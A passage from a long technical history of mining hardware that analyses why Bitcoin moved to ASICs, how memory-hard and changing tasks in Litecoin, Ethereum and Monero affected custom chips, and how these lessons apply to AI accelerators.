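| 65 nm | 1,194,000 | 700,000 | 3.4 | 1.3 | $48 million* |
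| 40 nm | 1,845,000 | 1,250,000 | 1.5 | 0.59 | $300 million* |
| 28 nm | 2,760,000 | 2,250,000 | 0.99 | 0.45 | $1.9 billion |
| 16 nm | 6,451,000 | 5,700,000 | 0.45 | 0.22 | $5.6 billion |

The starred amounts are calculated from the study's other figures.

The $610,000 threshold follows from the break-even formula. A 250 nm chip would mine at about a twelfth of the total cost of a GPU, so it breaks even once GPU costs exceed the NRE by only about 9%. At the study's total GPU mining cost of $2,320 per GH/s, $610,000 pays for about 260 GH/s. The whole Bitcoin network passed that hash rate in the first half of 2011.

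Masks make up 12% of the NRE at 250 nm but 88% at 16 nm. At the older nodes, most of the money goes on engineers, design software and packaging, and a mining chip needs little engineering. Khazraee and colleagues budgeted nine and a half months of one engineer's time to design and test the hashing circuit, based on their own experience of building one. They also assumed the designer would not have to license memory controllers or fast data links from other companies. Their video-conversion chip, which needs memory chips beside it, cost $2.2 million to develop at 250 nm, four times as much as the mining chip.

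These estimates use San Diego salaries and late-2016 prices, and they are probably too high for the first mining teams. The model puts the cost of a 130 nm chip at $790,000, while ASICMiner reported spending about $150,000, including its first small batch. In the model, the masks alone cost nearly twice what ASICMiner spent in total. One possible reason is that the model assumes up to nine layers of wiring, and a chip with fewer layers needs fewer masks. Cheap labour in China also kept costs down.

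The model still explains well which processes the first teams used. At the 2012 reward of 50 bitcoins per block and a price of $7, miners together earned about $18 million a year, and they could not spend much more than that for long. For total spending between $10.6 million and $34 million, 130 nm is the best choice under the model. ASICMiner and Avalon chose that process or one close to it, and only Butterfly Labs paid for a much newer one.

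### The same calculation for FPGAs

Both models compare ASICs with GPUs, but the most specialised machines on sale in 2012 were FPGA miners. The volume at which an ASIC becomes cheaper than FPGAs is:

crossover volume = NRE ÷ (FPGA cost per GH/s − ASIC cost per GH/s)

Avalon's chip cost up to $300,000 to develop. A Butterfly Labs FPGA Single cost $720 per GH/s, while Avalon's first ASIC machines cost $20 per GH/s. At a saving of $700 per GH/s, about 430 GH/s of ASICs would cover the development cost. That is the output of some 520 FPGA Singles, or about 2% of the network's roughly 20 TH/s in late 2012.

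The next table repeats the calculation with other assumptions.

| Assumption | NRE ($) | FPGA $ per GH/s | ASIC $ per GH/s | Crossover (GH/s) | Share of 20 TH/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avalon's first batch | 300,000 | 720 | 20 | 430 | 2% |
| ASICMiner's development cost | 150,000 | 720 | 20 | 210 | 1% |
| FPGA Mini Rig instead of Single | 300,000 | 610 | 20 | 510 | 3% |
| Avalon's March 2013 price | 300,000 | 720 | 83 | 470 | 2% |
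| *Moonwalk*'s 130 nm chip | 790,000 | 720 | 15 | 1,120 | 6% |
| A $100 million chip project | 100,000,000 | 720 | 20 | 143,000 | 710% |

The ASIC's price hardly affects the break-even point because it is so far below the FPGA's, but the NRE affects it much more. The last row uses the figure the Bitcoin Wiki quotes for chip projects of an earlier generation. At that cost, an ASIC would have needed seven times the whole network's hash rate to break even with FPGAs. Mining switched early partly because a mining chip is much simpler than most chips.

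List prices are an imperfect measure of what machines cost to make. Butterfly Labs' FPGA price included a profit, and a large buyer might have negotiated a discount. If FPGA hashing had cost half as much, the crossover would have doubled to about 880 GH/s, still only 4% of the network. Avalon's $20 figure makes the crossover too high instead, because the price of the first batch had to cover the NRE, which the formula then adds again.

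A list price also leaves out the wait for delivery. *The Unreasonable Fundamental Incertitudes Behind Bitcoin Mining* (2013) lists a bare Butterfly Labs ASIC at $75 in July 2013, with delivery in 100 days. At that year's average growth in difficulty, a chip delivered after 100 days would mine about a fifth as many bitcoins over its life as one delivered immediately. The $75 chip was therefore equivalent to one available immediately for about $370. Multiplying Avalon's $20 by the same factor of five would raise the crossover only to about 480 GH/s.

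Dollar prices also reflect bitcoin's exchange rate. Xie, Davidson and colleagues report in *Extreme Datacenter Specialization for Planet-Scale Computing* that a first-batch Avalon cost 108 bitcoins. The March 2013 machines cost 75, so the price fell 30% in bitcoins while quadrupling in dollars.

The risk of failure matters more than any of these adjustments. Only three of the six announced ASIC projects produced a chip. An investor who expected half of such projects to fail would want a successful one to save at least twice its NRE, which again puts the crossover near 860 GH/s. Including electricity lowers the crossover, because an ASIC uses far less of it. All these changes leave the crossover at a few percent of the network's hash rate.

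### Architecture and manufacturing

The first ASICs, made on older 130 nm and 110 nm processes, beat 45 nm FPGAs. *Moonwalk*'s figures suggest that even a 250 nm chip, made on a late-1990s process, would have used about 40% less electricity per hash than a quad Spartan-6 board, at a small fraction of the price.

A rough calculation separates the effect of the architecture from that of the manufacturing process. The energy a circuit uses per operation is roughly proportional to its capacitance (the charge its parts hold at a given voltage) times the square of the voltage. Capacitance falls in proportion to the size of the chip's features, so shrinking a circuit from 110 nm to 45 nm should cut its energy use by a factor of 2.4, or nearly 4 if the smaller circuit also runs at the lower voltage typical of newer processes.

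The first Avalon used about a fifth as much energy per hash as the quad board. If both had been made on the same manufacturing process, the Avalon's advantage would have been between 12-fold and 19-fold, a range that includes the 14-fold difference Kuon and Rose measured for ordinary logic circuits.

The same method explains most of the 90-fold gap between the quad board and Magaki and colleagues' 28 nm server. At its standard voltage, their hashing circuit used about 1.6 watts per GH/s, 28 times less than the board's 45. The newer process accounts for a factor of about 1.6 in that difference, and the fixed circuit for a factor of about 18. The remaining factor of 3 in the 90-fold gap comes from running the chips at 0.49 volts instead of 1 volt. Lower voltage makes a chip slower, so reaching the same hash rate takes more silicon. This suited ASICs because their silicon was cheap, whereas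 an FPGA owner would have needed to buy more of a much more expensive part.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, studied how mining ASICs improved after they were introduced. They used data sheets for 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to model what a chip's transistors should be capable of, given its process node, size, clock speed and power. They then divided each chip's actual improvement by the improvement expected from its transistors. They call this ratio the chip specialization return, and it measures how well the designers used the transistors.

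Between the first 130 nm ASIC and the 16 nm chips of 2016, hash rate per square millimetre of chip rose 510-fold. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, and better design for only 1.7. The contribution from design did not grow in the last two years of that period. Specialisation produced one large gain, with the move to ASICs, and later improvements in mining chips came mostly from better manufacturing.

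The switch was fast partly because SHA-256 leaves chip designers few options. In the blog Computer Architecture Today, Fuchs and Wentzlaff call mining a "confined" computation, meaning that its hardware implementation is fixed and simple. After a few one-time improvements, there is little left to redesign. One of these improvements, ASICBoost, saved about 20% by sharing work between attempts.

Mining companies also switched fabrication processes faster than designers could adapt. Fuchs and Wentzlaff say the move from 110 nm to 28 nm took 15 months, although KnCMiner's 28 nm machine came only nine months after the first Avalon. Energy efficiency improved less during that move than the better transistors should have allowed.

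Design still made a large difference between rival chips. Bitfury's 55 nm chip used less energy per hash than competing 28 nm machines, even though their smaller features alone should have halved their energy use. Bitfury's design was therefore about 2.7 times as energy-efficient, after adjusting for the difference in process. A good design could make up for one or two process generations, but competitors could copy its methods on a newer process.

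### Price, the halving and money from customers

The mining computation stayed the same between 2010 and 2014 while the market changed. Bitcoin's price rose steeply in 2013, but that was too late to explain the first ASICs, because all three successful teams had committed to their chips by the summer of 2012, when a bitcoin cost between $5 and $12. Higher prices in 2013 slowed the switch by keeping older machines profitable.

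The price rise did help pay for the ASICs that followed. At the January 2013 price of $13 and 25 bitcoins per block, mining earned about $17 million a year. Suppose miners were spending this amount on 130 nm ASICs. By *Moonwalk*'s figures, a 40 nm chip would cut their costs by about $15 million a year for an NRE of $1.8 million, so someone should have built one even if the price had never risen. Moving from 40 nm to 28 nm would have saved only another $600,000 or so, for $900,000 more in NRE. At the January 2014 price of $754, yearly revenue was about $990 million and the same move was worth $33 million. Without the price rise, ASICs would still have replaced FPGAs, but chip makers would have had less reason to rush to 28 nm.

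The reward halving of November 2012 made old hardware unprofitable sooner, but by two months at most. If the reward had stayed at 50 bitcoins and difficulty had followed the same path, a 285-watt graphics card paying 20 cents per kilowatt-hour would have covered its electricity cost until late August 2013 instead of early July. The quad FPGA board would have done so until late February 2014 instead of the end of January. These later dates are probably too late, because a higher reward would have attracted more machines and raised difficulty.

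Customers' money probably mattered more. ASICMiner's share buyers and Avalon's first 300 customers covered costs that a bank would have been unlikely to finance. Xie and colleagues write that Bitcoin enthusiasts financed, developed and deployed the first ASICs, and call this perhaps unprecedented in recent history. According to Magaki and colleagues, firms with more capital developed the second wave only after these chips had shown that a market existed.

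Without advance payments, small teams would have struggled to start, and the first ASIC might have arrived months later. It would probably still have come, because Butterfly Labs had venture capital and a data-centre company paid for Bitfury's chip. Advance payments explain who built the first ASICs and how soon. Such small sums were enough because non-recurring engineering (NRE) costs were low.

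### A contest for a fixed payout

Because the payout is fixed, inefficient hardware is also a greater disadvantage in mining than in ordinary computing. A company can still convert its videos on old machines, whatever hardware its competitors use.

Arnosti and Weinberg (2022), in *Bitcoin: A Natural Oligopoly*, model mining as a contest in which miners divide a fixed prize in proportion to their hash rates. Each miner chooses how much hash rate to run, knowing that adding more reduces what every unit earns, including the miner's own. In equilibrium:

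a miner's share of the network = 1 − (the miner's cost per unit ÷ the break-even cost per unit)

The break-even cost is the total prize divided by the total hash rate. A miner whose costs are 10% below the break-even cost ends up with 10% of the hash rate, and a miner whose costs are above it does not mine. When cheaper hardware lets others expand, the break-even cost falls, and miners who were profitable before have to leave.

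For a rough sense of how much this mattered, miners can be compared with a hypothetical owner of quad FPGA boards who was outside the contest and needed a constant number of hashes for another purpose. Replacing the boards with first-batch Avalons at $20 per GH/s would have saved enough on electricity to cover the purchase in about four months at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 13 months at 6 cents. At the March 2013 price of $83 per GH/s, it would have taken 16 months or more than four years, respectively.

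An ordinary user would have switched quickly if ASICs had sold for close to their manufacturing cost, but not at the prices miners were willing to pay. Competition among miners forced owners to respond to the ASIC's advantage within a year, though it did not create that advantage. In ordinary computing, owners could have kept working FPGAs for much longer.

Arnosti and Weinberg also offer a reason why manufacturers sold such profitable machines. In their model, a maker that charges too much loses its customers to the next-best maker, so competition pushes down the price of the best hardware until every active miner uses it. The model fits the crowded market of 2014 better than that of early 2013, when Avalon had almost no competition and could raise its price.

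In their model, miners choose hardware afresh, so it cannot explain why people kept FPGA boards running after ASICs arrived. *An Equilibrium Model of the Market for Bitcoin Mining* (Prat and Walter, 2018) allows for this by treating a mining machine as an investment its owner cannot reverse. When mining is unprofitable, other miners will not pay much for an unwanted ASIC, and nobody else has a use for it.

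In Prat and Walter's model, miners buy new machines only when revenue per unit of hash rate reaches a ceiling. If a rise in bitcoin's price pushes revenue to that ceiling, miners add machines until the larger network stops revenue per unit from rising further. If the price falls, they stop buying but keep their existing machines running. The ceiling depends on the cost of new machines and falls as the technology improves.

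In this model, a higher bitcoin price leads to more machines but does not permanently raise the income of each one, because the cost of new hardware determines that income. When the price of hashing hardware fell from $720 to $20 per GH/s, the ceiling on that income had to fall too, whatever happened to bitcoin's price. A rising bitcoin price could keep old machines profitable only until factories had produced enough ASICs.

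The model is less reliable on how long that took. It assumes that anyone can buy machines immediately and that technology improves at a steady rate, but the first ASICs were a sudden improvement, and most customers waited months to receive them. An early Avalon paid for itself in nine days, which could not happen in a market with free entry. The model also leaves out reward halvings and assumes that miners never switch machines off. In the 2021 version of the paper, Prat and Walter found that miners had put a significant share of their rewards into equipment, which supports the idea that new purchases absorbed much of the gain from higher prices.

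### Why nobody built an ASIC sooner

If an ASIC needed only 2% of the network to pay for itself, someone could have built one well before 2013, though not in the very early days, when mining brought in too little money. Magaki and colleagues give bitcoin's initial value as about 7 cents. At that price, all miners together earned around $500 a day, or $184,000 a year, which is less than the NRE of any chip in *Moonwalk*.

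By August 2011 this was no longer an obstacle. A Radeon HD 5970 then cost about $440 per GH/s, so an ASIC with Avalon's costs would have become cheaper than graphics cards once about 720 GH/s had been built, or 6% of the network's hash rate. It would have become cheaper than the $440 FPGA board on sale that month at less than 1%. Yet Butterfly Labs did not take its first ASIC orders until ten months later.

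One reason for the delay is that no single miner was big enough to justify an ASIC alone. The crossover volume was 430 GH/s, or about $310,000 of FPGA machines, while ArtForz, one of the largest early miners, had a farm of around 20 GH/s. A chip designer had to raise money from hundreds of people who had never met and who needed a reason to trust the designer. Butterfly Labs and Avalon's N.G. Zhang had earned that trust by selling FPGA miners, so the FPGA period gave ASIC makers customers as well as circuit designs.

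Many people also thought chips cost far more than they did, as mrb pointed out in 2013. Someone who expected to pay tens of millions of dollars would have dismissed the idea in 2011.

Uncertainty about Bitcoin's future was another reason to wait. An ASIC would have become worthless if Bitcoin had failed, whereas GPU miners could have sold their cards. Andresen took the Butterfly Labs announcement as a sign that this doubt was fading.

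As long as nobody had an ASIC, a team that delayed building one lost little. Once Butterfly Labs announced its ASIC miners and began taking orders, its competitors faced the prospect that one company's machines would collect most of a fixed payout. ASICMiner and Avalon both started serious work within weeks.

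## 2014 to 2026: coins whose mining task changed or needed memory

Bitcoin's mining task needed almost no memory and never changed, so Bitcoin's history alone cannot show how much either condition sped up the switch to ASICs. Other coins provide a comparison. Litecoin and Ethereum used tasks that depend on fetching data from memory, and Monero changed its task when custom chips appeared.

### Litecoin's small memory

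Litecoin launched in October 2011 as a close copy of Bitcoin that used a hash function called scrypt instead of SHA-256. Colin Percival had designed scrypt in 2009 to protect passwords. It required each password guess to occupy memory, so that attackers would gain less from custom chips.

In Litecoin's version of scrypt, each attempt fills a table with 1,024 entries of 128 bytes, or 128 KB. The machine then reads entries in an order that depends on the data, so it can't fetch the next entry until it has processed the current one. *Scrypt Mining with ASICs* (Watkins, 2022) estimates that a simple scrypt circuit would need about 139,000 clock cycles per attempt. At a billion cycles per second, that circuit would make about 7,000 attempts per second, while a full Bitcoin pipeline would make a billion.

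Watkins also found that memory access took 38% of scrypt's running time on an ordinary CPU. If a custom chip did all the arithmetic instantly but fetched data no faster, its gain would have a low ceiling:

maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ share of time spent on memory

The need to fetch data limits an ASIC's advantage over programmable chips, because memory is already a specialised, mass-produced part and ASIC designers have to use the same kinds as everyone else. If fetching data accounts for a 38% share, the maximum advantage is a factor of 2.6.

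Litecoin's table was too small for this protection to work. Watkins put the response time of DRAM, the memory on separate chips, at about 60 nanoseconds, and that of SRAM, which fits on the processor chip itself, at 0.75 nanoseconds. A designer could put 128 KB of SRAM next to each hashing circuit. According to *Scrypt vs RandomX* (2026), published by the Marscoin Foundation, which backs a small coin that also uses scrypt, Percival had warned that Litecoin's memory setting was too low. The first scrypt ASICs shipped by March 2014.

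The memory requirement reduced the advantage of custom chips. For both coins, the table compares Magaki and colleagues' simulated 28 nm ASIC servers with the HD 7970 graphics card.

| Advantage of the ASIC over the GPU | Bitcoin | Litecoin |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price per hash | 540 times | 59 times |
| Energy per hash | 820 times | 155 times |
| Total cost of ownership per hash | 1,057 times | 155 times |

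Memory takes up most of the Litecoin chip, and a custom design can't shrink that memory much. Memory also limits the savings from running at low voltage. Magaki and colleagues assumed that SRAM needs at least 0.9 volts, while the chips in their Bitcoin server with the lowest cost of ownership ran at 0.49 volts. The Litecoin chip still had a 155-fold advantage over graphics cards, which could not compete.

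### Ethereum's large memory

Ethereum, which launched in July 2015, used a task called Ethash that needs far more data. Each attempt reads 64 blocks of 128 bytes from unpredictable places in a dataset that started at about 1 GB and had passed 2 GB by 2018. That was too much to fit on a mining chip at a reasonable price, so machines had to fetch the data from separate memory chips. The speed of that memory sets a limit:

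maximum hash rate = memory bandwidth ÷ 8,192 bytes

AMD's Radeon RX 580, a popular mining card, can read 256 GB from memory per second, which allows about 31 million mining attempts per second. Owners got about 30 million, so the card was already close to the limit of its memory speed, and faster arithmetic would have added almost nothing.

Bitmain announced the Antminer E3, an Ethash machine, in April 2018 and shipped it that July. The company rated it at 180 MH/s on 800 watts, or 4.4 watts per MH/s. A carefully tuned RX 580 graphics card used about 4.5, not counting the computer around it. The E3 cost $800, perhaps half as much per MH/s as graphics cards at the time, so its advantage was mostly in price. The Antminer E9 of July 2022 used 0.8 watts per MH/s, compared with about 2 for the best tuned graphics cards.

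Some Ethereum developers wanted to block the 2018 machines by changing a constant in Ethash, which would have made a fixed circuit produce wrong answers. Ethereum never adopted the proposal, which is listed as stagnant in the project's archive of suggested changes, Ethereum Improvement Proposals. Miners still relied largely on GPUs until 15 September 2022, when Ethereum replaced mining with a system in which owners of the currency confirm blocks. Ethash's need for memory had kept programmable chips competitive for seven years without any change aimed at ASICs.

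GPU owners then had to find other uses for their hardware. Fortune (2022) reported in August that some miners planned to keep a mined version of Ethereum running. These miners argued that Ethereum Classic, an older offshoot, was too small to absorb all of Ethereum's computing power.

### Monero's hidden ASICs

Monero, a coin that conceals who pays whom, launched in April 2014 with a mining task called CryptoNight. Each attempt uses 2 MB of memory, 16 times as much as scrypt but still little enough to fit on a custom chip.

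On 11 February 2018, dEBRYUNE and dnaleor announced in *PoW change and key reuse* that Monero would resist ASICs. They argued that only a few companies could make such chips, so a government could require the chips to have a remote "kill-switch" or their owners to have a licence. Licensing ordinary computers would be much harder. They conceded that ASICs might be inevitable for any mining task, but planned to modify CryptoNight slightly at each of Monero's twice-yearly software upgrades. These upgrades are hard forks, so everyone has to install the new rules or end up on a separate blockchain.

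Bitmain announced a CryptoNight machine, the Antminer X3, the following month. Kurokawa (2018), in *Forking for ASIC Resistance*, compared it with an AMD graphics card and found it about 40 times as energy-efficient. According to Kurokawa's figures, it was closer to 150 times as energy-efficient as AMD's cheaper 400-series cards.

Monero changed its mining algorithm, CryptoNight, on 6 April 2018, and almost half of its hash rate disappeared. About 500 MH/s, equivalent to nearly 2,300 of Bitmain's X3 miners, stayed on the old blockchain, where ASICs built for the earlier version still worked. Kurokawa thought this might be the total output of Bitmain's machines, but noted that nobody can tell for certain which hardware produced a given hash.

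Custom chips had probably been mining Monero for months before Bitmain announced one. Each block contains the winning nonce, and mining machines differ in how they choose nonces, so new hardware can leave a visible pattern, according to the data company Coin Metrics. One such pattern began after block 1,400,000, which Monero reached around September 2017, according to the newsletter TFTC. The hash rate rose steeply in the same period. The news site BeInCrypto reported that the pattern disappeared immediately after the April fork.

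Monero changed its mining task again in October 2018, but ASICs came back within months. In February 2019 an analyst known as MoneroCrusher estimated that they supplied more than 85% of the hash rate, according to CryptoSlate. MoneroCrusher believed that manufacturers now made their machines choose nonces at random to avoid detection, although the nonces were still less evenly spread than truly random ones would be.

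The third change, in March 2019, supported this estimate. CryptoGlobe (2019) reported that the hash rate fell by more than 80%, while BeInCrypto cited a mining website that showed a drop from 1.32 GH/s to 96 MH/s within days, or 93%. If ASICs had supplied 85% of the hash rate, the remaining machines would have produced about 200 MH/s. The 96 MH/s reading was probably lower because some miners were slow to update their software and were temporarily missing from the count.

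These changes had drawbacks. The smaller network was easier to attack, and the April 2018 fork left several rival coins running on the old rules. Kurokawa also questioned whether the fork had been necessary, because ordinary hardware could have supplied more hash rate than the ASICs if enough people had used it. Matching 500 MH/s would have taken 1.25 million of AMD's 400-series cards and about $22,500 of electricity an hour. By the same article's figures, the equivalent X3s would have used about $150 of electricity an hour.

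### RandomX

On 30 November 2019, Monero replaced CryptoNight with RandomX, a mining task that changes with every attempt. Riccardo Spagni, Monero's former lead developer, wrote on Hacker News in May 2026 that the team had simply become tired of adjusting CryptoNight.

A RandomX miner turns each input into random programs and runs them on a simulated processor. Trail of Bits' *State of the Art Proof-of-Work* (2019) explains that this processor accepts any eight bytes as a valid instruction, so random data always makes a working program. Each attempt runs eight programs of 256 instructions 2,048 times each, or about 4.2 million instructions in total. Each program's output determines the next program, which stops miners from running only the easy ones.

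The programs use as many parts of an ordinary CPU as possible, including its circuits for whole numbers, fractions and encryption. They also need 2 MB of working memory, which fits in a CPU's cache, and read from a dataset of about 2 GB. They are designed this way so that anyone building an ASIC would have to "basically reimplement an entire CPU", RandomX developer Howard Chu told FXStreet (2019).

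Monero's hash rate rose from 309 to 952 MH/s in the week after it switched from CryptoNight to RandomX, according to FXStreet's *Monero (XMR) hash rate jumped by nearly 200% in seven days* (2019). This does not show that the number of miners tripled, because the two algorithms require different amounts of work per hash.

CryptUnit reported at the time that Chu expected RandomX to favour CPUs over ASICs for at least three to five years. Less than four years later, in September 2023, Bitmain released the Antminer X5, which ran at 212 KH/s and used 1,350 watts. According to the Spanish-language news site CriptoNoticias, Spagni argued that the X5 was a board full of CPUs using RISC-V, a free set of processor instructions, and not an ASIC.

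Its successor, the Antminer X9, runs at 1,000 KH/s and draws 2,472 watts. Bitmain began selling it on 26 December 2025, with deliveries due to start in July 2026. The next table compares both machines with AMD's Ryzen processors, using test results from SChernykh's *RandomX v2 testing*.

| Machine | Power (W) | Hashes per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Antminer X5 | 1,350 | 157 |
| Antminer X9 | 2,472 | 405 |
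| Ryzen 9 9950X, full power | 285 | 95 |
| Ryzen 9 9950X, limited power | 100 | 199 |
| Ryzen 9 7945HX, laptop processor | 62 | 318 |

The X5 was less efficient than a good desktop CPU running at limited power. The X9 is about twice as efficient as that CPU and about 1.3 times as efficient as the laptop processor. The CPU figures leave out memory, fans and power supplies, so the X9's real advantage is larger. One tester's whole computer drew 140 watts with a processor rated at 88 watts. If the power figures for the other CPUs were raised by the same proportion, the X9 would be two to three times as efficient as the best two.

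The X9 also saves space and assembly work. The retailer MillionMiner offers it for $6,399 and, on its page *Bitmain Antminer X9 1MH*, equates one machine with 100 to 125 high-end CPUs. But by SChernykh's measurements, 37 of the fastest CPUs tested would match it at full power.

The Marscoin Foundation's March 2026 statement that no RandomX ASICs existed is true only under Spagni's definition, which excludes boards of CPUs. MillionMiner says that Bitmain built the X9 around its own RISC-V cores, tailored to RandomX. These cores still have to run programs, so the X9 is not a fixed-function machine like a Bitcoin miner.

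Monero's developers responded by adding a second version of RandomX to the main code in February 2026. Each attempt requires 53% more operations, but a CPU can do much of the extra work while it would otherwise be waiting for memory. As a result, CPUs did 16 to 65% more work per joule in tests by SChernykh and others. A machine that gained nothing from that waiting time would lose about a third of its hash rate. If this were true of the X9, it would make about 265 hashes per joule, slightly fewer than the laptop processor's 271 under the new version.

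That result is uncertain until the new version is running on the live network, which requires another hard fork. Nakamura, in *Monero Network Upgrade 2026*, expects it in late 2026 or early 2027, with no fixed date. The analyst Hugo Quinteiro told CoinPro, a cryptocurrency news site, that Bitmain would respond with new optimisations and that Monero might have to keep changing the task indefinitely.

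So far the X9 has not caused a surge like the one Bitcoin had in 2013. On 26 October, more than three months after deliveries were due to begin, Monero's hash rate was still below its January peak, according to EconoTimes' *Monero Hashrate Reaches 7.17 GH/s, 4.9% Below January Peak* (2026). A thousand X9s would supply about 14% of that hash rate. More X9s could be running than the change in hash rate suggests if CPU miners left as the new machines arrived.

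By keeping mining on CPUs, RandomX prevented control by one chip maker, but it did not prevent concentration, because a large group of ordinary computers could easily start mining together. In 2025 a separate blockchain project called Qubic directed its members' machines to Monero. Monero.how's *Monero Weekly Roundup* (2026) says Qubic had more than half of the hash rate before it began to withdraw in spring 2026. *The Qubic Minority Report*, by Deshe, estimates Qubic's share at 28 to 35% based on an examination of the blocks, which is better evidence than an unsupported claim of a majority.

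### FPGAs after Bitcoin

FPGAs returned to mining around 2018, on smaller coins that had no ASICs. Miners used cards designed for data centres, such as the BCU1525, and later machines made for mining, such as the Osprey E300 and BlackMiner F2. Most owners bought their configurations from specialist programmers, paying $20 to $200 for each card and mining task, according to MiningBoard's *FPGA vs ASIC mining*, a commercial guide.

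FPGAs gained the most over graphics cards where a hash consisted almost entirely of logic, as in Bitcoin. They did poorly at Ethash, which depends on memory bandwidth. The BCU1525 can read about 77 GB per second from its memory, which limits it to about 9 MH/s, less than a third of what an RX 580 achieved. Xilinx's later Alveo U280 can read 460 GB per second, but that raises the limit to only 56 MH/s, and the card costs thousands of dollars.

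FPGAs were useful for mining Vertcoin, a coin that repeatedly changed its hash function, because they could be reconfigured. According to MiningBoard, owners of the BCU1525 FPGA board kept mining by loading a new configuration. In January 2021, Vertcoin switched to a mining task based on random reads from a file of more than a gigabyte, which suits graphics cards better.

Other coins also reacted to FPGAs. Users of LBRY, a publishing network with its own coin, asked for a fork in 2018 after a new machine from the manufacturer Baikal appeared. Kurokawa, who worked on LBRY's blockchain, thought the machine was probably an FPGA. Monero's developers wanted RandomX to remove FPGAs as well as ASICs, according to FXStreet's *XMR/USD ignores the hard fork activated on Monero network* (2019). In its audit (2019), the security company X41 ruled out an economically viable FPGA version of RandomX but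 said that ASICs needed more research. An FPGA can be set up to work like a CPU, but the result is slower and larger than a real CPU.

Manufacturers build ASICs for a coin once it becomes valuable enough. MiningBoard says that the Osprey E300, an FPGA miner, mined Kaspa for nearly two years before ASICs arrived. Kaspa launched in November 2021 and had ASICs by mid-2023, so the E300 had 20 months at most. FPGAs mined Bitcoin for about as long before its ASICs arrived.

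FPGA mining still exists in 2026, but on a very small scale. MiningBoard lists 15 FPGA devices and 803 ASICs, and shows a daily profit of $0.23 for an Alveo U280. At that rate, even a $1,000 card would take about 12 years to pay for itself.

GPUs are the more common choice for a new coin. *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts* (Uko, 2026) describes Pearl, a coin whose miners multiply matrices, the main arithmetic of AI. A study estimated that Pearl's network has computing power equal to 320,000 Nvidia RTX 3090 cards. The cards multiply random numbers, and Pearl has no way to check whether any of the work is useful. GPUs already contain circuits for this kind of arithmetic, so an FPGA would offer little advantage.

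### Whether changing the task only delays ASICs

Critics of ASIC resistance argue that custom chips always arrive in the end. The dates support them.

| Coin and task | Task in use from | First custom machines | Energy advantage over programmable chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin, SHA-256 | January 2009 | January 2013 | About 820 times (GPU) |
| Litecoin, scrypt | October 2011 | By March 2014 | 155 times (GPU) |
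| Monero, CryptoNight | April 2014 | After September 2017 | 40 to 150 times (GPU) |
| Ethereum, Ethash | July 2015 | July 2018 | None in 2018, about 2.5 times in 2022 (GPU) |
| Monero, RandomX | November 2019 | September 2023 | Up to about 4 times (CPU) |

The Bitcoin and Litecoin ratios are for simulated 28 nm machines, which were better than the first ones on sale. None of the later tasks went longer without an ASIC than Bitcoin's, which was not designed to resist them. But these delays are a poor measure of how hard each chip was to build, because Bitcoin was nearly worthless for its first two years, while later coins became valuable sooner and the mining-chip industry was already established.

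Memory requirements and changes to the mining task had a much clearer effect on the size of custom machines' advantage. That advantage was smallest for Ethash, which needs gigabytes of memory, and for RandomX, whose task changes with every attempt.

ASIC makers can also build in some flexibility by hardwiring the parts of a task that are unlikely to change and making the rest adjustable. Monero's early modifications were deliberately light, so that ordinary hardware would keep its speed, and they left most of CryptoNight for a designer to reuse. This may explain how ASICs returned within four months of the October 2018 change, when ASICMiner had needed seven and a half months for a much simpler chip. The manufacturers may also have known about the change in advance, since Monero develops its software in public.

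However, each adjustable part of a chip needs extra circuits to control it, and a chip that can run every possible RandomX program is a CPU. Bitmain could adapt to RandomX only by giving up most of the advantage that a fixed circuit had provided.

Frequent changes also make it harder to recover a chip's design cost. The two-for-two rule is based on a chip that works for a full year. If the next change makes the chip useless after three months, halving the running cost pays for the design only when yearly spending is eight times the NRE, instead of twice. Monero's hidden ASICs suggest that a valuable coin can still meet that condition.

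FPGAs therefore remain useful for tasks that are worth speeding up but change faster than someone can design and manufacture a chip for them. The tasks also have to consist mostly of logic, because otherwise graphics cards or CPUs do them as well for less money. In mining, only small coins have met these conditions, and those that grow tend to attract ASICs or change to a task that FPGAs do badly.

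## 2013 to 2026: FPGAs and custom chips for AI

In 2016, Magaki and colleagues argued that other large computations would follow Bitcoin's path from CPUs to GPUs, then FPGAs and finally ASICs, because an organisation can justify more specialised hardware as it spends more on a computation. AI is a good test of this prediction because companies now spend far more on it than miners spent on hashing. So far, AI has only partly followed this path. Google was using a custom AI chip by 2015 without having deployed FPGAs first, and GPUs are still the main AI chips in late 2026.

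### AI as a workload

Neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, spend most of their time multiplying matrices. These matrices hold the network's weights, which are numbers set during training. Matrix multiplication has been central for decades, but network designs keep changing.

*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) lists what Google's first AI chips were running in July 2016. Simple layered networks accounted for 61% of the work, LSTMs (networks for sequences such as speech) for 29%, and convolutional networks, used mainly for images, for 5%. None of the six networks tested in the paper was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in June 2017. The largest had 100 million weights. The start-up Positron is now designing a server for models with more than 16 trillion,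 according to CNA's *AI chip startup Positron's valuation skyrockets in latest funding round*. A chip built to multiply matrices would still be useful for a transformer, unlike one wired for a single 2016 network.

Memory matters much more than in Bitcoin mining. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a typical model has to read all its weights to produce each one. For a single user, this sets a limit:

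maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights in bytes

*Positron's Asimov puts memory first* (Peddie, 2026) gives a usable memory bandwidth of 2.76 trillion bytes per second for Positron's planned chip, Asimov. With a model of 8 billion one-byte weights, that allows at most 345 tokens per second. Faster arithmetic would not raise this limit, just as it did not help graphics cards with Ethereum's Ethash. A server can produce more tokens in total by processing many users' requests as a batch, because it then uses each weight it fetches for all of them. The benefit of faster arithmetic therefore depends on the batch size.

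Large models also have to be divided between chips, which exchange results at every step. Magaki and colleagues limited their prediction to large numbers of independent jobs and excluded single computations that need many machines to work together. Answering users' requests mostly involves independent jobs, but training a large model is a computation of the kind they excluded.

Faults are also harder to detect in AI chips than in mining chips. A mining chip that makes mistakes loses only the hashes it gets wrong. A wrong number inside a neural network can lead to an answer that looks normal, and checking it may mean running the network again. Google therefore considered only hardware with error-protected memory, which ruled out some Nvidia GPUs. On the GPU it used, Nvidia's K80, error protection and a fixed clock speed cut memory bandwidth by a third. Networks tolerate coarse rounding, so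 designers can use numbers of 8 bits or fewer, but they can test the effect of rounding before they build the chip.

### Google's TPU and Microsoft's FPGAs

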